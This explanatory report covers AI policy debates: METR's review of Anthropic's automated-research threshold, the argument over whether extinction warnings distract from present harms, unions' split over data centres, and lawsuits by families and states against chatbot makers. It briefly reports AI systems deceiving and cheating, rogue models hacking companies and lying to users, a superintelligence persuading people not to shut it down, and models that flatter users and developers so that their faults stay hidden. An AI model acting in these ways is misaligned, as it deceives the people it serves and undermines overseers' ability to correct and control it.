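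That last possibility matters a great deal. If a quarter of the work cannot go faster, because experiments need computer time or a person has to judge the results, then research as a whole can run at most four times as fast, however capable the models become. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where even sceptics now expect AI to do well.

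Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for this situation, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic published a new report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

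This episode supports the safety advocates' first step as well as their second. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data, and the two still disagreed about whether the alarm might already have gone off. Models are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

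A common reply is that people will have plenty of chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the machines off. He has since become more worried. Others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep us around.

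Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the chances to intervene before a superintelligence exists from those that come after, and they have little faith in the later ones. By definition, a superintelligence plans and persuades far better than humans do, so it could probably obtain resources without our help and talk someone out of shutting it down. This argument depends heavily on the definition and won't persuade readers who doubt that anyone can build such a system. But for those who accept the possibility, the chances that matter all come before the system exists, and the pace of progress determines how long they last.

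Extra time is only useful if people can do something with it. Amodei thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes another year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

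### The distraction argument

Many people in AI ethics object that this concern with the future is unfair to people AI already harms, such as a job applicant whom a biased system rejects, because warnings of catastrophe leave less attention, money and lawmakers' time for them. They also argue that the warnings flatter the companies and make their executives sound like the experts to consult.

In 2023, Gebru called talk of existential risk a diversion and said it came from the same people who were pouring money into AI companies. *Nature* wrote in an editorial that year that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply. Some people in the industry also take this side, and a company can find it convenient to call the future speculative as well as to talk about it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global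 affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and that predictions about its future powers were speculative.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these four effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

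Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. Executives have a great deal of influence, but they had it long before anyone asked them about extinction, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually used theirs to play risks down.

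On steering the discussion, the authors note that in 2024 Google's chief executive publicly called biased results from its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That year, whistle-blowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which a company that profits from fear would have little reason to do. On legislation, the authors point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

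Even if all four effects were real, attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. The authors concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to reduce existential risk, so a funder who cared only about extinction would not pay for it. On balance, they judge the distraction argument largely unsupported.

That seems right, but a claim can be unsupported without being false. Much of the analysis consists of examples, such as a governor signing a deepfake bill, which don't show whether more would have been done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The authors also cite a 2023 review which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funds, but their share of the total could have shrunk. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

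Some of the examples are also out of date. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Posts about the warning drew 142 million views on X, and by the next afternoon members of Congress from both parties were expressing alarm, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios noted that much of the backlash had until then been about jobs, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres. Warnings of catastrophe can evidently get Washington's attention within two days, but this doesn't show that the older complaints lost ground. Senator Sanders, who called a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for the following week, also wanted a moratorium on data centres.

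### An experiment on public concern

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, using two American samples and one that was half British and half American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the various dangers. If the distraction argument held for public opinion, people who had just read about extinction should have worried less about present harms.

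| What participants rated | Effect of reading about existential risk | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Up 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in two studies | Unlikely |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Up 0.18 and 0.12 points on a five-point scale | Unlikely for the larger figure; quite possible for the smaller |
| How serious immediate harms would be | Down 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in one study, up 0.11 in the next | Borderline for the fall; quite possible for the rise |
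| How likely immediate harms are | Up 0.36 and 0.07 points on a ten-point scale | Quite possible for both |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that favours the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance once the authors corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in their largest sample. People in that sample also thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

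The experiment is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it didn't test the effect of years of such headlines. It also tested the part of the argument that is easiest to refute, because survey respondents can rate both dangers as serious, while a foundation with one grant to give or a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

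### Two research fields that seldom meet

Safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields, which may be part of why people ask whether one field's work distracts from the other's. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers, which they identified using keywords and a language model from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Moving from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5% if the field labels were random.

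The authors also stress how much the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of researchers sit on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when the authors shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from the ordinary structure of research networks. Of the researchers they mapped, 51% had at least one keyword from each field in their work. That is a loose standard, but it suggests a less distinct boundary than the 83% figure does.

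For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. They had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the rest, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 made a serious attempt to join them, and 32 attacked the other field. Of those 32, 26 were ethics papers.

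Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their method would also count a paper about a software fault as disengaged when its authors had no reason to mention fairness. Most scientific papers ignore neighbouring fields. The scores are also somewhat subjective, since the authors' own scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read the model's explanations and revised some of their judgements. Still, the small number of hostile papers suggests that the public quarrel of 2023 was never typical of either field's research.

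Both fields study opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak regulation, and they overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI should follow. They also need each other's results, since some methods that make language models less toxic also bias them against marginalised groups. The papers that discuss competition between developers largely agree that racing undermines precautions, which is close to the safety advocates' argument about pace.

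None of this settles the question of funding. Researchers who never cite one another can still compete for the same grants, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that competition for funding may be one of the main causes of open hostility, though they did not study it. Nobody has yet tested the most serious version of the distraction argument, that donors and lawmakers give less to people already harmed because they are thinking about extinction.

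### When company leaders ask to slow down

The charge that warnings flatter the companies became harder to judge in 2026, when people inside those companies began to ask for slower progress. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

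Amodei followed in September, though in January he had warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without evidence (Amodei, 2026). He was now convinced that the industry had to slow down, citing AI's growing part in its own development and the Hugging Face incident. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

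Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation in November. It includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

To safety advocates, a developer's request to slow down looks like confirmation of their concerns. Developers see their models weeks before the public does, and the request seems to go against their interests because they make money by moving fast.

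Critics think it serves those interests well. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei gave these critics some support when he wrote that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

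We cannot observe motives, but we can look at how much each proposal would disadvantage the people who make it. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, which exposes it to embarrassment, and METR did embarrass it. But Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published, and used that right heavily. The proposed waiting period is a better test, because it would bind whichever company was ahead. If Anthropic kept to such a wait while its rivals did not, it would be hard to accuse it of self-interest.

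Motives are little help in judging whether AI is speeding up its own development, which outsiders can check if they get access to the data, but they matter a good deal in deciding who should write and enforce the rules. Karpf does not think Amodei should be trusted with that job even if his fears are sincere, and the PauseAI organiser who sees every frontier company in the same race to the bottom would presumably agree.

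## What do unions want from AI policy, and where do they disagree?

The AFL-CIO's Workers First Initiative adds an education campaign and a task force of state federations to the federation's eight principles on AI. Unions broadly agree on what employers should be allowed to do with AI. They agree much less about data centres, because AI threatens the jobs of some union members and creates work for others.

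### The Workers First Initiative

Most of all, the AFL-CIO wants employers to negotiate with unions before introducing new technology. If workers still lose their jobs, it calls for advance notice, income support, retraining and help finding other work. It also says employers should not use AI to stop people from organising, and warns about surveillance systems that can alert managers when somebody says "union".

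Other demands would protect individual workers. Employers would have to tell workers what data they collect about them, and could collect it only if workers opt in. A human would review automated decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing, and workers could appeal these decisions without fear of retaliation. Workers could also use their professional judgement to override an AI system, which matters most where lives are at stake.

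A few demands go well beyond the workplace. The AFL-CIO wants AI systems tested before and during use, protection for whistle-blowers, and legal liability for harm to workers or the public. Safety advocates want much the same from frontier companies, though they have different harms in mind. The federation also calls its agenda "AI safety", but its principles do not mention superintelligence, a pause or data centres.

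The task force began in the summer of 2025 and works on state and local laws. Its co-chairs are Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts and Lorena Gonzalez of California. Unions need laws because a right to bargain over AI does little for workers without a union, and most workers have none. In 2025 about 11% of American construction workers and 5.9% of other private-sector workers belonged to a union, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Membership is especially low in legal services, finance and office administration, which are among the sectors most exposed to AI. Researchers at the Brookings Institution call this the "Great Mismatch", according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026).

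Britain's union federation, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), published its demands in April 2024 as a draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. Employers would have to assess the risks of an AI system and consult unions before using it for important decisions about staff. Workers could ask for an explanation of such a decision and have a human reconsider it. The bill would also ban emotion-recognition software that works to employees' disadvantage. Like the AFL-CIO's principles, it deals with how employers use AI and does not address the pace of AI development.

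### Different jobs, different demands

Mills Rodrigo (2025) found in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* that American unions used similar language about AI until it reached their own members' workplaces. Their demands then began to vary with the kind of work their members do.

| Workers | What AI does, or could do, to their work | What their unions ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and writers | Copies voices, faces and scripts | Consent, payment and credit |
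| Journalists | Writes articles | Human oversight of everything published; no layoffs because of AI |
| Nurses | Overrides their judgement and monitors them | No unproven AI in clinical settings |
| Teachers | Changes how pupils learn and teachers prepare lessons | Training, and safeguards for pupils |
| Drivers | Drives the vehicle | A human safety operator on board |
| Car workers | Lets a factory make as much with less labour | A 32-hour week |
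| Construction workers | Creates demand for data centres | Union labour on site, and no bans on building |

Nurses and drivers make nearly opposite assumptions about how well AI works. Nurses fear that hospitals will rely on AI that does the job badly. National Nurses United says hospital managers are using untested AI to replace nurses' clinical judgement and justify unsafe staffing. In its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, over 60% did not trust their employers to put patients' safety first when introducing AI. The union campaigns on this issue, so its survey isn't neutral evidence.

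The Teamsters, who represent 1.3 million workers, including many drivers, worry more that AI will do the job well enough to replace drivers. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, says the whole point of a robotaxi is to get rid of the driver. The union also argues that driverless vehicles endanger the public. The vehicles' makers reply that human drivers kill and injure too many people to justify keeping them once the vehicles are safer (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). If the vehicles do become safer, the Teamsters will need to rely on Finn's other argument, that companies should share the gains with workers. Governors in California and Colorado have vetoed union-backed bills that would have required a human driver in autonomous trucks.

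The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has a closer relationship with the companies. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a combined $23 million over five years to an academy, run with the AFT, that offers teachers free AI training. This gives the union some influence over how teachers use AI tools, and gives the companies access to a profession that will introduce millions of children to those tools. AFT president Randi Weingarten now wants a pause on dangerous frontier systems, which could stop the work of the companies her union has partnered with.

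Few of these unions oppose AI itself. The National Domestic Workers Alliance, an organisation for nannies, cleaners and carers, has built its own AI tool, Ask Aya, which explains members' rights and coaches them to negotiate with employers.

### How performers can switch off their replicas

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won unusually precise AI protections after striking against video-game companies for nearly a year. Under its 2025 Interactive Media Agreement, companies must disclose any planned use of a digital replica (an AI copy of a performer's voice or likeness) and obtain the performer's informed consent. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike.

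Suppose an actor has let a studio use a copy of her voice to generate extra lines for a game. If the actors then strike, the studio could keep producing dialogue with the copies, and she would be helping to break her own strike. If she suspends her consent, the studio can't use her copy during the strike. The strike then has leverage because the studio again needs work that only its performers can do.

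The clause protects people whom the AI imitates. It helps less against a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in particular, because the studio needs no one's consent to use it. Actors could still lose work to such voices, so they have reason to bargain over replacement as well as copying.

Writers face a similar problem over credit. A studio could ask a model for a rough script and then hire a writer to "rewrite" it, which normally pays less than writing the original. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract blocks this by barring AI from receiving a writing credit and studios from using it to undercut minimum pay. Both contracts bind only the companies that sign them.

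### Do union leaders expect powerful AI?

Many unions expect AI to replace a great many workers. Axios reported that at an April event, Senator Sanders said millions of truck, bus and taxi drivers would very likely lose their jobs within ten years unless people reacted. Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous".

Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, said the working class had to get its fair share of the profits, and has been pressing for a 32-hour week. If a new machine lets a factory make the same number of cars in four days instead of five, the owner can dismiss a fifth of the staff or everyone can work a four-day week. The demand therefore makes most sense as a response to AI if AI greatly raises output per hour. Some of AI's promoters also predict shorter weeks. Fain's union had said little publicly about AI as recently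 as October 2025.

Unions can expect large job losses without expecting superintelligence, or even good software. The public-sector union AFSCME, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), complains that officials short of money use the availability of AI as an excuse to cut services and jobs. Doctorow makes a similar argument. North Shore AFL-CIO, a local branch in north-east Ohio, instead compares the present with the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that it takes the technology itself very seriously.

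The union leaders at the April event were also less united than they appeared. Of the half-dozen or so from AFL-CIO unions, only those of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown in data-centre construction, according to Bloomberg Law. The nurses' union has formally endorsed Sanders's moratorium bill, but the flight attendants' union has not.

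### The compromise in Minneapolis

The AFL-CIO's 65 unions had to choose a common position on AI at their convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. Speakers attacked workplace surveillance, digital replicas and discriminatory algorithms under a banner that read "AI should work for us". Delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

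The resolution called for union labour to build data centres and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. It did not ask politicians to stop data centres. Lynch said they could be built responsibly and would serve hospitals and universities. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, thought the resolution fell short. She wanted all the unions to meet and work out how AI affects each industry, and she wanted a plan to shape the technology from the start instead of reacting to it.

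The compromise gives the building trades what they most need, and other unions have accepted it. Weingarten said in the spring that the AFT had not called for a data-centre moratorium, although its affiliate for university professors had endorsed one. She said her union was "deferring to the AFL-CIO". In practice the construction unions have something close to a veto over the federation's position. Their umbrella group, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), is one of the AFL-CIO's largest members and represents more than three million workers in the United States and Canada.

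The AFL-CIO faced a similar dispute when miners and construction workers disagreed with other unions over climate policy. Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, says the federation eventually found a way to handle it. He thinks AI is harder because the technology itself is the threat. An electrician who helps build a data centre may be contributing to technology that replaces another union's members.

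This may be one reason Weingarten can ask for a pause on frontier systems but not on construction. A construction ban would put identifiable union members out of work within months. A pause on the most dangerous systems would mainly affect AI companies, whose staff are seldom in unions, although a long pause could reduce demand for construction too.

### Why the building trades want data centres

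Construction workers move from project to project, and when there isn't a next one they live on unemployment benefit until it runs out. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that private spending on non-residential construction would have fallen by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026 without data centres. Data centres account for only 2.3% of all American construction spending, but the work is concentrated in a few places. An apprentice told Labor Notes that they make up 60% of the work for one electricians' branch in Columbus, Ohio (*On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise*, 2026).

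An industry survey estimates that about a third of data-centre construction uses union labour, roughly three times the rate for construction as a whole. Unions secure much of this work through project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for a single project before it begins. In April NABTU announced a labour agreement under which 14 unions would supply the workers for an Oracle and OpenAI campus in Michigan. The campus should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026).

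In May the electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data-centre construction and for strong labour standards instead. Don Slaiman, an official of its Washington branch, wrote in the *New York Times* in August that the centres offered the best opportunity for manual workers in generations. He argued that if unions reflexively rejected them, the jobs would move to states where unions are weaker.

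Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, answered Slaiman in the *Guardian* in September. He argued that labour should unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible. Turner's members do the kind of office work that AI companies hope to automate, so Slaiman's promise of more jobs for electricians does little for them.

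Some construction workers also have doubts. Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, interviewed members of nine local branches and found anger about conditions and worries about higher electricity bills. A union steward in California described 58-hour weeks on an Amazon site so crowded that workers yelled at each other to move their ladders. The apprentice in Columbus said there were hardly any fully qualified electricians on site to train people like her. Both used false names because union officers did not want members to criticise the projects in public. Nine branches can't represent the whole industry, and the magazine is sympathetic to members who challenge their leaders, but these accounts show that some members don't share their officers' enthusiasm.

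### The American Infrastructure Alliance

In September 2026 several construction unions formally joined with companies in the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026), which describes itself as the first nationwide coalition of labour and business for responsible data-centre growth. Its corporate backers are OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data-centre operator that Blackstone owns. The unions include the IBEW and those representing plumbers and pipefitters, sheet-metal workers, ironworkers and insulators.

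The alliance wants state and local officials to set standards for data centres in 2027 and, in return, not to ban new ones. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance planned its first campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Union members are supposed to help persuade officials that companies can build responsibly.

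They will often be arguing against their neighbours. The alliance's own poll in Ohio found that 67% of people had an unfavourable view of data centres and 18% a favourable one. The figures reversed when the pollsters described centres that kept electricity costs low, created jobs and paid taxes. This suggests that opponents can change their minds, but respondents had to take those promises on trust, and residents at a council hearing may not believe them.

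Construction unions are open about the political help they offer. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that unions sell "how you're engaging the community" as well as skilled work, and that it is "helpful to have us in the room". AI companies can hire non-union electricians, but a local construction worker is more persuasive at a planning meeting than a lobbyist from California.

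Other unions had already taken a different position by the time the alliance appeared. Turner's article had come out two weeks earlier, and the nurses were backing Sanders's moratorium. AFSCME's resolution *Data Centers* (2026) had warned in August that water utilities and local governments would come under pressure to supply the centres. Stephen Lerner, a veteran union organiser, wrote in October that labour would hasten its own decline by allying with the industry against a growing popular movement.

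### Should unions bargain with data centres or fight them?

In *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Ginny Hogan thinks the construction unions could use their position to help other workers, and she sees opportunities for them to ally with opponents of data centres. The magazine summarises her argument as a case for demands on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits.

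The argument depends on how much the companies need the unions. Developers mainly needed workers to build data centres when nobody minded them, but now that most people object to having one nearby, developers also need local allies, so unions can ask for more in return for their support. Unions now ask mostly for jobs, good pay and apprenticeships. They could also refuse to publicly support a project until its backers agreed to support, for example, a law giving office workers long notice of layoffs caused by AI.

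If the developer refused, electricians would lose the work, while most of the benefit of success would go to office workers, drivers and nurses. Electricians would therefore need much more solidarity than it takes to sign another group's letter. Developers may also turn to non-union labour, which already accounts for about two-thirds of data-centre construction. Hogan has written separately about Meta's attempts to avoid union workers.

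Lerner wants labour to join the opponents of data centres. He helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign, which organised more than 100,000 workers in the 1980s and 1990s. His In These Times article, *It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers*, argues that the data centre boom could weaken the unions that welcome it. By his account, unions represented 80% of American construction workers at the end of the Second World War, mostly under master contracts that covered many employers. As unions weakened, single-project agreements replaced those contracts. Union members now move to the best-paid big projects, and non-union firms take over the ordinary work they leave behind. When the big projects end, unions may not get that work back. Lerner says this happened in the 1970s and 1980s, when the construction of Washington's Metro system absorbed the city's union builders.

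This warning is serious despite NABTU's record membership in 2025, because a union can gain members while its share of the industry falls. But turning down data centres would not by itself bring back the ordinary work. Unions would still have to organise the firms that build houses, shops and schools, and could use dues from data-centre workers to try.

Lerner argues more broadly that unions grow when they belong to a wider movement, as in the 1930s, and he sees opposition to data centres as the next such movement. The comparison overlooks that in 1935 Congress gave most private-sector workers a legal right to organise, which a campaign against data centres would not do. Still, a union that wants to recruit office workers will find it awkward to explain why the labour movement is helping OpenAI build data centres.

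Both writers count on public opposition, but for different purposes. Hogan's bargain requires opponents who are strong enough to frighten developers but will accept a data centre on better terms. If those opponents win a permanent ban, the construction unions have nothing left to offer developers. Lerner's strategy could still work under a ban, but it asks the building trades to give up work that some of their branches now depend on, and offers them little in the meantime.

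Labor Notes reported in December that some senior building-trades officers were starting to compromise as local resistance blocked projects. In August the labourers' union had praised Pennsylvania's new state standards for data centres, and its president said that growth "cannot come at the expense of our workers or communities", according to LIUNA (2026). Such standards might protect residents from higher bills without addressing the jobs AI could replace. To win Hogan's broader demands, construction unions would have to be willing to withhold their support from a project, but those in the American Infrastructure Alliance have already promised to support the campaign against bans.

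## What do child-welfare campaigners share with the other groups?

Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death are easier allies for AI's critics than the building trades, because they have no construction contracts to protect. Their case also doesn't depend on a theory of AI's future. A chatbot can harm a lonely teenager whether it is a word-guessing program or a step towards superintelligence, so capability sceptics and safety advocates can support the same rules. But most of these campaigners' demands concern people under 18, and a company can meet those demands without conceding much to anyone else.

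Some campaigners are bereaved or injured families. Megan Garcia founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation after her son's death, and Parents RISE! is a network of parents whose children suffered harm online. The Heat Initiative presses technology companies to deal with child sexual abuse on their platforms. Common Sense Media, best known for rating films and apps for families, is much larger and has more experience bargaining with legislators.

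Young people lead the campaign groups Encode and Design It For Us. Encode works on both children's safety and catastrophic risk. It helped develop SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It also backed a federal measure on AI in nuclear weapons systems.

### Garcia's lawsuit

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after developing a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. When she sued, the company argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections covered what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a Florida judge rejected that defence and let the case go ahead under product liability law, which deals with defective goods. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 1119* (2026), the two sides have since settled, so no jury decided whether the company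 was responsible for Sewell's death. Character.AI has barred users under 18.

One judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the argument is useful well beyond children's chatbots. The Constitution restricts what legislators can do about a model's output if that output is the company's speech, but if the model is a product, its maker is responsible for the design. The committee's staff defended limits on chatbots for children with a line from the law professor Cass Sunstein, "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped". The same reasoning would support limits on AI agents that break into computers.

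The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits.

### Attorneys general join the two causes

In 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, in a case against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

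Eight more states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI on 14 October. They say ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's claim that the company's recklessness had produced "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

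The states can put such different dangers in one lawsuit because they rely on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. If OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, that matters both to parents and to people who fear rogue agents. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says the states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Weingarten wants to ban the same kind of AI.

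OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users and has found nothing else close to July's Hugging Face incident. The states' evidence on children may all predate August, when the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they did.

California sued OpenAI in November, also over deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). All these cases are at an early stage. The states are following New Mexico, which won $942 million from Meta over false claims that its platforms were safe for children. Such cases have led to payments and changes to products, but are a poor guide to whether a state judge would forbid a line of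 research.

The Heat Initiative went further on 12 November. With the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations, it sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses over loss of control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face incident and then lists others, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) states the aim. The plaintiffs want a court order, not damages. This is one of the clearest cases so far of a child-welfare group acting on safety advocates' main concern.

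### Which demands help against other dangers?

California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, contains most of what child-welfare groups ask for. Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond like a person and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

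| Demand | What it means in practice | Does it serve the safety agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and submit to independent audits | Largely. Auditors could look for other faults too, but some dangers arise before release |
| Liability for developers | Families can sue over certain failures, such as missing crisis referrals | Yes, though no company could pay for a catastrophe |
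| Limits on manipulative attachment | Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation | A little, because flattery is also a training fault |
| Age limits | Companies check ages, or treat every user as a child | No |

The first row needs the most qualification. Adam's Law requires companies to assess physical, financial and psychological harm to children, as well as invasions of privacy and discrimination. It doesn't require them to assess whether a model can help make a weapon or resist correction. The model behind July's hack was experimental, so a check just before public release would have come too late. Safety advocates would need the same kind of testing to cover models that companies use only internally.

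The demand about attachment also bears on AI safety. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so models learn to flatter. The committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. A model that has learned to flatter may also give its developers the answers they want, which would make its faults harder to find. But Adam's Law restricts flattery only towards children, and a company could comply by changing how the model responds to teenagers without fixing the underlying tendency.

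In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent AI companies a list of demands that would also help safety advocates. They wanted testing before release, reporting channels and protection for employees who raise concerns, recalls of dangerous products, and safety decisions kept separate from revenue decisions. The demands were a response to chatbots that flatter and mislead people, and few of them depend on the user's age.

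Other movements get less from Adam's Law. It excludes chatbots that employers provide only to their own staff, so it does little for unions in most workplaces. But the Californian teachers' union CFT wanted it to ban chatbots from simulating friendship with children, and the state's Catholic Conference supported it. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked legislators to protect all users and not just children, but they did not.

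### Common Sense's deal with OpenAI

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill sponsored by Common Sense Media that would have kept minors away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the industry for the veto. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules, and OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law.

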